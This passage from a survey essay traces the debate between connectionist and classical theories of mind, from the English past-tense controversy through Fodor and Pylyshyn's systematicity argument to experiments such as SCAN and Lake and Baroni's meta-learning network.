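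McClelland and Patterson's most interesting argument is that if irregular verbs come only from memory, it is odd that they look so much like regular ones. Of 181 irregular verbs, 59% have a past tense that ends in T or D. "Kept" and "told" have a regular ending and a changed vowel, and "sang" keeps the consonants of its stem. By McClelland and Patterson's count, only four verbs, "be" and "go" and their relatives, share nothing with the general pattern. A network can produce "kept" with the same weights it uses for every other verb, plus a small adjustment for the vowel. Under the words-and-rules theory, memory supplies "kept" whole, and its resemblance to regular verbs plays no part in producing it. Pinker and Prince would answer that the resemblance is left over from older rules and from the ease of remembering similar words. That may well explain how the words arose, but under words and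 rules the mind still makes no use of a regularity that a learner could exploit.

### The rematch on invented verbs

Invented verbs remain the best test, because nobody can have memorised their past tenses. Prasada and Pinker found that resemblance to known verbs helped irregular answers ("splung") but not regular ones, once they allowed for the fact that some of their verbs, such as "ploamph", sounded odd. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes avoided this problem by using only natural-sounding verbs. English has more than 300 verbs that end in a sound like the last one in "rush" or "laugh", and all of them are regular. People gave higher ratings to the regular past tense of an invented verb when the verb belonged to such a reliable group, so resemblance matters for regular verbs too. Albright and Hayes explained the ratings with a program that learns many overlapping rules, each with its own reliability,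 rather than with a network.

Albright and Hayes's invented verbs became the standard test for modern networks. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the debate with an encoder-decoder, in which one recurrent network reads the sounds of the stem in order and another produces the past tense sound by sound. Trained on about 4,000 English verbs, it learned nearly all of them, including the irregular ones, and correctly inflected nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. It needed neither triples of sounds nor a ready-made list of changes, and one version learned several verb endings with shared weights. Its preferences on the invented verbs also matched people's better than Albright and Hayes's rule program did. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms no longer applied.

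In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same network design many times from different random starting weights, and found that its match with people varied widely between runs. When they treated each run as one participant and pooled the answers, the network matched people less well than Albright and Hayes's rules did. They did not dispute that the network could learn English verbs, but their results largely overturned the 2018 finding that it generalises as people do.

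In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez revisited the argument in German, asking speakers for the plurals of invented nouns. The answers varied widely, and speakers used two of the rarer endings more often on odd-sounding nouns. An encoder-decoder favoured the ending that people chose most often, but it did not reproduce the variety or the greater use of the rarer endings on odd-sounding nouns.

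In 2025 Valentin Hofmann, Janet Pierrehumbert and colleagues gave GPT-J, a language model from 2021, invented adjectives to turn into nouns. They chose this task because the usual English past tense is too regular to tell rules from analogies, whereas adjectives like "sensitive" and "curious" may take either "-ity" or "-ness". A rule model and an analogy model predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is regular, but the analogy model did much better where it varies. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often particular words had occurred in its training data, while people seem to go by how many different words they know that follow a pattern. So a system can handle new words fluently by comparing them with old ones, though not quite as people do.

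Such models are poor stand-ins for a child. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters roughly 10 million to 100 million words, and report that models trained on so few are much less impressive.

### What each side has given up

Nobody now defends the 1986 network's coding of words as triples of sounds, its single layer of weights or the sudden change in the verbs it was trained on. McClelland and Patterson also accept that sound alone does not determine the past tense. Pinker gave up the traditional view of irregular verbs as a bare list, and his theory no longer requires regular forms to be absent from memory. Its rule has been reduced to the ending "-ed", a symbol for the category of verbs and a general operation that combines the two, which might also form phrases. The argument that a network could not learn the regular pattern without a built-in rule has also failed.

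Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won, but thought that language researchers had adopted the main ideas behind the 1986 network, above all attention to the statistics of what people hear. The two sides may also be harder to tell apart now. McClelland and Patterson conceded that a rule model with graded strengths, sensitivity to meaning and memory for particular words could match the evidence as well as a network does. They would regard such a model as a summary of what the network's connections do. Pinker would still ask whether it contains a symbol for "verb" that applies to "ploamph" as readily as to "walk".

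## The argument from systematicity

Later networks showed that a network can learn the English past tense without a built-in rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument is harder to answer with a working network, because they accepted that networks can carry out any process a symbol system can, within the limits of a finite memory. They objected that the connectionist account does not explain why human abilities come in the groups they do.

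Fodor and Pylyshyn began with language. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. If we learned languages by memorising a huge phrase book, many people could say one but not the other, because a learner can memorise one entry without another. People do learn vocabulary in this piecemeal way, since knowing "cat" is no help with "deciduous conifer". But the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand related ones, a property they called systematicity. They held that thought has it too, because to understand a sentence is to think the thought it expresses.

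Their argument has five steps:

1. Minds are systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, and nobody has a mind that can think just seventy-four unrelated thoughts.
2. The classical account explains this. Both thoughts contain the symbols JOHN, LOVES and MARY, combined in the same way, so a mind equipped for one is equipped for the other.
3. The connectionist account does not explain it. A network can have a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", and nothing in connectionist principles makes such a network less likely than one with both.
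4. A connectionist can guarantee systematicity by giving the network representations with shared parts, and processes that respond to those parts. But that network implements a classical system.
5. So connectionism either fails to explain a basic fact about minds or describes only how the brain carries out classical processes.

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states the conclusion as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, their theory is not an alternative to the language of thought.

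Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that it makes no difference to their argument whether a node is a single unit or a pattern over many. Nor, they claimed, does it help to use separate units for an item in each role, as Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 1987. Such a network could represent "John loves Mary" by turning on units for John as lover, for loving and for Mary as beloved. But the unit for John as lover would be no more closely related to the unit for John as beloved than to a unit for having a handle, so a mind could have either John unit without the other.

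A connectionist might also accept structured representations and still hold that thinking consists of associations between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn traced this view to the philosopher David Hume. They objected that association depends on how often things have occurred together, whatever their structure, so the view gives the mind structured representations but no process that uses their structure.

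### Unlimited thoughts and simple inferences

An older argument for mental symbols starts from productivity, the apparently unlimited number of thoughts a person can think. Adding "It's not the case that" to the front of an English sentence makes another sentence, and this step can be repeated without limit. A finite mind can have an unlimited range of thoughts only by building them from a finite stock of parts.

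Nobody thinks an unlimited number of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limits on memory and attention, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. In a Turing machine, memory and program are separate, so lengthening the tape doesn't change the table of instructions. Adding units to a network changes its connections, which are its program. This contrast was fair for most networks of the time, but it doesn't hold for transformers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it can take in a longer text, up to a limit, without new connections.

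Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that human thought is productive, because people can barely understand a sentence such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences put an unusual load on memory, and that anyone can follow other sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as the nursery-rhyme sentence about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat. But they saw that a connectionist could refuse to set aside people's actual limits. The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it needs only short sentences that people clearly understand.

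A similar argument concerns inference. People infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store", and from the same sentence with Sally added. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, nobody makes the inference with two people and with four but not with three. The classical rule that derives "A" from "A and B" covers all these cases, until the list becomes too long to remember. In a network with a separate node for each premise, each inference needs its own connection, so the network could make the inference only for odd numbers of people.

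Inference also requires the parts to keep their meanings. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. Smolensky had suggested that what a word contributes in different contexts need only be roughly equivalent. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what kind of rough equivalence would guarantee the conclusion. It is not enough for each relation to be transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and we cannot infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

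### The difference between behaviour and explanation

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) use a tiny language to show why good behaviour is not enough. The language has only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", these sentences cover every way John and Mary can love themselves or each other. Suppose everybody in some population understands all four sentences and no others.

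The simplest way to build a speaker who uses this language without mistakes is to store the four sentences in a list, each with its meaning. But a list could just as easily contain only three of them, or have a sentence about the weather in place of bRa, so it doesn't explain why everybody has these four. A description with two names, one relation and a rule that either name can go in either place explains this, because it produces exactly those four sentences.

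Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the brain might still store the language as a list, which is probably the most efficient method for so few sentences. This concession weakens the argument more than they allow. If each brain holds only a list, the symbolic description correctly picks out the pattern, but something else, such as the way people learn, must cause everyone's list to be complete. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a stronger claim, that the parts of mental symbols are physically present in the brain and cause what people do.

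A list of sentences looks like a much worse account of language when the vocabulary grows. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, traces the argument to work in linguistics in the early 1960s, when Fodor and Noam Chomsky stressed that people constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them. A child who knows "John" and "Mary" and hears "John likes Mary" can soon use "likes" in all four combinations of the names. With 100 names, one new verb allows 10,000 new sentences. A symbol system gains them all by adding one symbol, while a list needs 10,000 new entries. Nothing about a list explains why a speaker would gain all these sentences together.

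Aizawa also points out that systematicity combines two facts. The ability to think that John loves Mary depends on the ability to think that Mary loves John, and the two thoughts are about the same people and the same relation. The first kind of dependence could exist without the second fact. In some minds, the ability to think that John loves Mary might depend on the ability to think that the cat is on the mat. The classical account explains both facts with one assumption, that the thoughts share their parts. A connectionist who merely stipulates that networks have nodes in matching pairs has to add an assumption that explains nothing else.

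This is a strong argument against lists and networks that work like them. But a network that learns "likes" from one example and then uses it in every combination does not work like a list, and a connectionist can try to explain how its training made that possible.

### Chalmers's objection that the argument proves too much

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a gap in the reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with one node for each thought has no structured representations, and then that the same is true if a pattern over many units replaces each node. Every network represents things in one of these two ways. If the reasoning is sound, no network can have structured representations, not even one that implements a Turing machine. But such a network can have them, as Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed, and so can the brain.

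Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who has a proof that life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she has proved that life arose nowhere else. Since the proof fails for the Earth, there is no reason to trust it about other planets.

Chalmers argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn mistakenly treat a distributed representation as a single node spread over many units. If each concept has its own fixed unit, then turning on the units for John, loving and the girl gives the same state whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John. In a distributed network, the pattern for John can change with John's place in the sentence, or appear on different units, and later processing can use the difference. Fodor and Pylyshyn had therefore shown only that a distributed representation can lack structure, not that it must.

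A defender can instead read the argument as claiming that only a system whose complex representations literally contain their parts can be systematic, and that only classical systems have such representations. Networks that implement classical systems then meet this requirement automatically. Chalmers replies that the first premise assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove. This is a little unfair, because they did defend it on the grounds that they knew of no other mechanism that could make minds systematic throughout. In 1988 that was a respectable reason to prefer the classical account, but it holds only until somebody describes another mechanism. Smolensky soon claimed to have one, and Fodor and Brian McLaughlin denied that it met the challenge. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* likewise treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, and judges the inference invalid.

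In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin also raised the standard by demanding that systematicity follow from a theory as a law. They complained that a connectionist could wire up an unsystematic network as easily as a systematic one. Chalmers answered that other, unsystematic networks are irrelevant. A human brain with different wiring might be unsystematic too, and nobody thinks this counts against the claim that human brains are systematic. The relevant question is whether minds that grow up in different circumstances still turn out systematic.

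Connectionists would then have to identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and give an account of development that explains why learners reliably end up with that property. Chalmers thought that connectionists had found suitable properties but had no account of development. These two requirements are a fair statement of what connectionists must explain, and they don't require the explanation to be classical.

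### Symbol systems with gaps

Several philosophers replied that the classical account does not explain systematicity either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley argued in 1997 that a classical system can, depending on its rules, recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

Goodale and Mascarenhas show how a classical system can fail to be systematic. Let I(a, b, c) stand for "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". The grammar of a symbol system would normally allow any name in any of the three places, but a designer could write one that allows only a in the first place and only b and c in the others. The system could then represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire, but not that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. It would still be classical by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, because its representations have parts and its processes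 can respond to those parts.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that classical systems are systematic "by default". The grammar with the gap is more complicated than the ordinary one because it has to sort the names into two classes, so a theorist who proposes it has to justify it. A connectionist instead has to explain why a network would be systematic, because a network can represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire without representing Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing separately.

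This reply has some force, but less than it seems. Real grammars often include such complications. English, for example, uses "he" for the one who loves and "him" for the one who is loved, and speakers learn the distinction without trouble. A grammar that is simpler for a theorist to write down is also not necessarily one that a brain is more likely to develop. And what a network does by default depends on its design. A transformer starts from the same list of numbers for "John" wherever the word occurs, so some sharing of parts is built in.

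According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the appeal to defaults, so in 2014 they restated the symbolic view in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the mappings between them. They aimed to identify exactly which symbolic theories have to be systematic. Such a result would remove the vagueness of "by default", but psychologists would still need evidence that human minds fit one of those theories.

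Matthews thought the dispute depended on what counts as an explanation. Matthews (1994), in *Three-concept monte*, argued that Fodor and his allies would accept only explanations of a kind that classical models alone can give. Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity*, went further and called the classical explanation "little more than a promissory note". That is too harsh for the four-sentence language, where the classical explanation is complete, but it is fairer for people, because nobody has listed the basic symbols of human thought or written down its grammar. The claim that this grammar has no gaps therefore depends on the assumption that it is simple.

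### Johnson's doubts about the definition

Most writers on both sides have illustrated systematicity with an example or two. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, tried to define it and concluded that every definition is either false or trivial.

On a natural definition, a language is systematic if words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence without making it ungrammatical. English is not systematic in this sense. "Put" and "stow" are both verbs that take an object, but one can say "John stowed his gear" and not "John put his gear". Similarly, "described" cannot replace "showed" in "Alice showed Martha the book", and "every" cannot replace "each" in "The men each read the book".

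One might answer that "put" and "stow" belong to different kinds, but if we keep dividing kinds until replacement always works, every language is systematic by definition. Linguists do not divide words this way either. "Boil" allows "The meat boiled" but not "Mary boiled", if Mary is the cook. "Eat" allows "Mary ate" but not "The meat ate". "Cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb, both of which include "cook", and they gain nothing by adding a third kind for verbs like it.

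Johnson argued that calling a network unsystematic has no clear meaning unless we know the right way to sort words into kinds. Suppose a network accepts "John shot Sue", "Sue shot John" and "John loves Sue", but rejects "Sue loves John". We could call it unsystematic, or we could say it has learned a perfectly systematic language whose kinds of word differ from those of English.

A defender of the argument can answer Johnson's examples well, though not all of his doubts. Johnson asked which sentences are grammatical and deliberately set aside which ones people can understand. Everybody understands "Alice described Martha the book", although it sounds wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn's main claim was about what people can understand and think. A person who can think that John stowed his gear can surely think that he put it somewhere.

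Johnson answers that a language of thought might have odd restrictions of its own, as every natural language does, and that our intuitions about this are poor evidence. That is true, but it does not affect the simplest cases. Aizawa needs no general definition for his version of the argument, because he asks only why certain abilities depend on one another, beginning with pairs such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

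Johnson also conceded some truth in the remark that nobody's language consists of sixty-seven unrelated sentences. Johnson thought this was because languages have rules for combining words and a structured vocabulary, and that researchers would do better to study these directly. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own explanation of the systematicity of language. So Johnson's criticism counts more against their confidence that systematicity is an obvious fact that every theory must explain, whatever it assumes about grammar.

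### How systematic people are

Other critics have called the systematicity of thought a myth, and Fodor and Pylyshyn offered little evidence for it beyond examples. They admitted that the extent to which natural languages are systematic is uncertain. Idioms are an exception, since someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" may still not know that "the man kicked the bucket" means that he died. Apparent gaps in thought may not reflect limits on how the mind combines ideas. Johnson can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere but not a large sphere inside a small box, and this may be because the second arrangement is impossible.

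Fodor responded to the charge of patchiness by arguing that even a little systematicity is a problem for rival theories, because they are compatible with there being none. Aizawa restates the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. This makes the argument easier to defend but removes some of the classical advantage. A simple grammar predicts that any name can go in any place. If people's abilities have real gaps, or if people handle typical cases better than odd ones, as in the experiment Lupyan cited on recognising who is acting, then classical theorists also need an extra assumption. They usually appeal to limits on memory and attention, or to the influence of other knowledge, and each appeal needs its own evidence.

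Some critics accept that thought is systematic but attribute this to language. Antoni Gomila, David Travieso and Lorena Lobo proposed that people acquire related thoughts because they learn a language whose sentences are related. Aizawa objects that this does not explain why learning the sentences would make people able to think the corresponding thoughts. If sentences have parts and thoughts do not, a child should be able to work out the grammar of "Mary loves John" and still be unable to think that Mary loves John. The objection has force if thinking a thought is separate from processing the sentence, which those who believe that people do much of their thinking in words would deny.

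Animals would provide a cleaner test, since any systematicity in their thought could not come from language. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that if an animal can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, it can also learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They expected exceptions only where a whole pattern has special importance, such as the shape of a predator. They were "prepared to bet" on this, but they cited no experiments.

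### What survives

The argument still stands as a challenge to connectionists to explain why human thought is always systematic. Training a network until it handles both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" shows only that networks can be systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied.

The dilemma is much weaker. It depends on the claim that only classical structure could meet the demand, and the support for that claim was the lack of a rival in 1988. Classical structure also needs an added assumption to meet the demand, namely that the grammar of thought has no gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that both sides need further assumptions, and that nobody has yet found a standard of explanation that classical theories can meet and connectionist ones cannot. The classical theorist needs a smaller assumption to explain a sentence like "Mary loves John", but the connectionist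 may well have the advantage with idioms and other effects of context.

Even if the classicists are right on this point, many questions about the mind remain open. Chalmers imagines two behaviourists who tell the first cognitive psychologists to either ignore conditioning or admit that their theories merely implement behaviourism. Conditioning was real, but it was only one of the things the mind does, and the same is true of combining ideas. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that networks might explain whatever the mind does by statistical inference, although they doubted that it does much this way. How much it does depends on whether a network that learns from statistics also learns to recombine what it has learned, reliably enough that failures need a special explanation.

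## Experiments on whether networks generalise systematically

Fodor and Pylyshyn warned that a network might handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Experimenters can check for this by training a network on some combinations of words and testing it on others they held back. A network that fails is a poor model of anyone who passes, but passing does not explain why minds are systematic. How much a pass means also depends on which combinations the experimenters held back.

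### Grades of systematicity

In 1990 Mark St. John and McClelland trained a network to work out who did what to whom in simple sentences. Ten nouns and ten verbs, in the active and the passive, made 2,000 possible sentences. After training on 1,750 of them, the network interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly.

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, argued that this result was weaker than it looked. Each noun comes first in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. If some noun had never come first during training, all 200 of those sentences would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if St. John and McClelland picked them at random. So the network had almost certainly met every word in every position, and the test only paired the words in new ways. Hadley distinguished three grades:

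- Weak systematicity: the network handles new sentences, but training has already shown it every word in every position.
- Quasi-systematicity: it also handles sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if training included a simple sentence with the same word in the same position, such as "Jane saw Tom".
- Strong systematicity: it handles a word in a position where training never showed it.

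In 1994 Hadley added a harder version, strong semantic systematicity, in which the network must also get the meaning of such sentences right.

People seem to reach the strong grade of systematicity early in life. Hadley imagined a girl at the zoo who learns the word "otter" when her mother points one out, and soon remarks that this otter is chasing the other one. In 1993, the psychologists Tomasello and Olguin found that children under 23 months could use an invented noun as the object of a sentence after hearing it only as a subject.

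In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman describes training a recurrent network to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as an object. Early in training, the network did not predict "boy" as a possible next word after "the girl talks to", but after 10,000 training trials it did. "Boy" had appeared as the subject of verbs such as "eat" and "give", which took human subjects in this artificial language, so the hidden units came to represent it much as they represented "girl" and "Sue". Because those words had appeared as objects, the network began to predict "boy" as an object too.

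The network is less likely to generalise in this way if "boy" is very common everywhere except in one position. Elman regarded this as a strength, since a word is sometimes absent from a position because the language does not allow it there. For example, English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice".

### Marcus's training space

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, asked whether a network can extend a relation to items with features absent from its training. Suppose a network with five input and five output units learns to copy patterns that all end in 0, so that 01100 gives 01100 and 10110 gives 10110. When Marcus informally asked adults what 11111 should give, they consistently answered 11111.

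A standard network tends to answer 11110. The fifth input unit was always off during training, so its weights never changed from their random starting values. The correct output for the fifth unit was also always off, so that output unit learned to stay off. Marcus (2003) notes that some networks make this kind of inference, which few if any people would make.

Marcus argued that the feedforward and recurrent networks then popular could not generalise outside the training space, his term for the region covered by the features in the training examples. Many of these networks gave each word its own unit, so every new word lay outside the space. A symbol system avoids the problem because an instruction to copy the contents of a variable works on any contents.

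Elman replied that a network's failure with a unit it has never used is like a person's inability to see infrared light. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop cells that respond to them. Infants who learn new words in an experiment already know the sounds in those words, whereas a network with one unit per word must represent a new word with a unit it has never used. If the network instead represents each word as a pattern over shared units, a new word can fall within the space covered by its training.

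This is a fair answer about words, and it means the limit depends partly on how the modeller codes the input. The copying example is harder to dismiss, because people treat copying as one relation while the network learns to copy each digit separately. Transformers avoid some of this difficulty because they use the same weights at every position.

There is also room to dispute what a learner should be allowed to know in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansen and Watter trained networks in 2012 on word codes that included sensory and motor features of the things named. The networks accurately judged the grammar of sentences whose words had never occurred in training. The codes may have revealed the words' grammatical categories, but Jansen and Watter pointed out that a child who has just learned a word has the same information about the thing it names.

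### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested the argument on the kind of network that then dominated machine translation, and they presented their results in 2018. They invented a language of commands called SCAN. The network reads a command and writes out a sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and jump. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump, and "jump around left" means turn left and jump, four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, and "after" reverses the order of two actions. SCAN's thirteen words form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions.

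They trained 180 designs of recurrent encoder-decoder, each on 100,000 presentations of commands and their actions, and held commands back in four ways:

| Held back for the test | Example | Best design, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" | 99.8 |
| Commands that take more than 22 actions | "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" | 20.8 |
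| Every combination with "turn left" | "turn left twice" | 90.3 |
| Every combination with "jump" | "jump twice" | 1.2 |

Training on a random 4% of the commands was enough for 93% accuracy on the test commands. This is impressive, but a random split tests something close to Hadley's weak grade of systematicity, because every simple command inside the test commands had also occurred in training, even when training covered only 2% of commands.

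The networks failed on long commands partly because they stopped producing actions too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is the most informative result. Each command appeared many times in training, but only on its own. The action of turning left also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while the action of jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump". The network's internal state for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk" (similarities of 0.73 and 0.65, where 1 is the maximum), but its state for "jump" had a similarity of at most 0.15 to that for any other command.

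Lake and Baroni noted that the test could be called unfair, because nothing in the training showed the network that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training. With eight of them the network got 38.3% of the rest right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Someone who understood what "twice" means would not need 32 examples. Even where the network did well, its errors were strange. One network that had nearly mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

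They found the same weakness in a small translation experiment. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight similar sentences, such as "you are not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced by "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in its training data.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Loula and colleagues in which networks recombined familiar words somewhat better. It also describes a study in which convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small sliding windows, beat recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would find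 "jump twice" easy.

### Practice on changing grammars

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many small tasks with similar rules, so that it could learn how to generalise. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), compared the network with people, and concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

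They tested 25 people, recruited online, on an invented language whose phrases stand for rows of coloured discs. Each person studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new phrases, with the examples still in view. The words, in one version, worked like this:

- "Dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
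- "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

"Kiki" applies last, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green. A fourth colour word, "zup", was the counterpart of "jump". People learned it in isolation and then had to use it in combinations.

People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. In 24.4% of their errors, they gave one colour for each word, as if "fep" were a colour too. In 23.3% of the errors involving "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without any examples, and 17 of them used one colour per word, in the order of the words, and gave a different answer for each phrase.

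The network, a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode it received study examples and a new phrase as a single input and had to produce the matching discs. Since "dax" might be a colour in one episode and an instruction to repeat in the next, the network had to learn to work out the meanings of words from the examples instead of storing them in its weights. Lake and Baroni excluded the grammar they had used with people from the training and kept the weights fixed during the test.

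| | People, % | Network, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that gave one colour per word | 24.4 | 56.3 |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3 | 13.8 |

These figures come from sampling the network's answers in proportion to the probability it gave them. The most systematic of ten trained networks got every phrase right when it always gave its most probable answer. A network of the same design trained only on the 14 study examples got none right in ten attempts. Phrases that people found hard also tended to be hard for the network.

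The shared errors are weaker evidence than the scores. In a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the right answer with an error of the kinds people make, so the network learned to make such errors, though it still made word-by-word errors more often than people did. A symbolic model that knew the grammar and made the same kinds of errors predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The main experiment therefore does not favour the network over a rule-follower that makes mistakes. The network predicted people's guesses better than the symbolic model when there were no examples, but its training for that task included other participants' guesses, which the symbolic model could not use.

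Lake and Baroni then returned to SCAN. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong, so the newer design alone had not solved the problem. With the new training, the error fell to 0.22%. This training shuffled the meanings of the action words between episodes, so "jump" sometimes took the place of "walk" and appeared in phrases like "jump twice". The network learned that such words are interchangeable, which the earlier networks had not, but Lake and Baroni had chosen which words to shuffle. The network still got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in training.

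They suggested that children may become systematic through incentive and practice, though they did not claim that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars. They noted that the ability to combine functions seems to develop between infancy and pre-school, and that children get better at learning words as they grow. This suggestion begins to provide the account of development that Chalmers had said connectionists needed.

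### What the network could not do

Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the most systematic version of the network, which Lake and Baroni had trained on right answers only. The function words in its training grammars always produced between two and eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the meaning of "fep" from "three times" to another number, the network handled numbers within that range, though less well for longer outputs, which had been rarer in training. It could not learn "nine times" or "once", which simply leaves the colour unchanged. It even failed to copy an answer already present in its input if the answer came from a rule outside the range.

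When retrained without any rules of length four, the network could not reliably learn "four times", although it had practised shorter and longer rules. This is a failure to fill a gap between training examples, whereas Marcus had worried about extrapolation beyond them.

The network was also unreliable with the same grammar that people had learned. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new phrases from that grammar and tested the network on each one with every pairing of words and colours. It was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25.

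One of the phrases that gave the network trouble has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "zup" is yellow, the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network could interpret the same phrase with "zup" in place of "dax", but with "dax" it was right for 1,993 of 4,320 pairings, or 46%. In another 24% it gave an answer that would be correct if "blicket" applied last, which the grammar does not allow. Shuffling the study examples raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 64%. With the examples in a fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

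These results overturn the description of the network as perfectly systematic, which was based on ten phrases. They do not yet show that people are more systematic, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, and people had already got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. Still, it is hard to believe that a person would handle green but fail on yellow, or learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times".

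The experiments are also limited to one small network. For larger ones, Goodale and Mascarenhas cite Lake and Baroni's own finding that the language model GPT-4 scored 58% on the task with the discs. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of how the models of 2026 would perform.

### The same standards for people and networks

Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, accept that perfectly systematic training data do not by themselves make a network systematic. They think large language models have come much closer to being systematic, partly because predicting the next word across a huge range of texts resembles training on changing grammars. In each new text, the model has to predict what comes next from what came earlier.

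They also argue that critics should make the same allowances for networks as for people. If limited memory excuses people's trouble with deeply nested sentences, it may also excuse some of networks' failures on long sequences. This argument is reasonable for sequence length, but limited memory would not explain why a network does worse on yellow than on green.

Griffiths and colleagues cite the many new sentence structures in GPT-2's output as evidence that language models recombine what they have learned. GPT-2 also produces new sequences of words at about the same rate as human writers. Mistakes could account for some of this novelty, since "the dog are barking" would probably count as new, but most of the text is grammatical, so they cannot account for all of it. The models are less reliable about facts than about grammar, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that the models' productivity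 is weaker in meaning than in syntax.

Such counts refute the idea that a language model only repeats what it has read, but they are a looser test than SCAN because nobody chose which combinations to keep out of the training data. A sentence with a new structure may still have every word in a familiar position, in which case producing it would show only Hadley's weak or middle grade of systematicity. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people in combining ideas, though a smaller one than ever before.

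The difference in data is much larger. Elman cited an estimate that children hear 10 million to 30 million words by the age of three. At that rate, hearing a trillion words would take at least 100,000 years, and a large language model learns from more than a trillion. The adults who learned the language of discs had a lifetime of experience with English, but they needed 14 examples and an average of 23 minutes, with no practice on other invented grammars.

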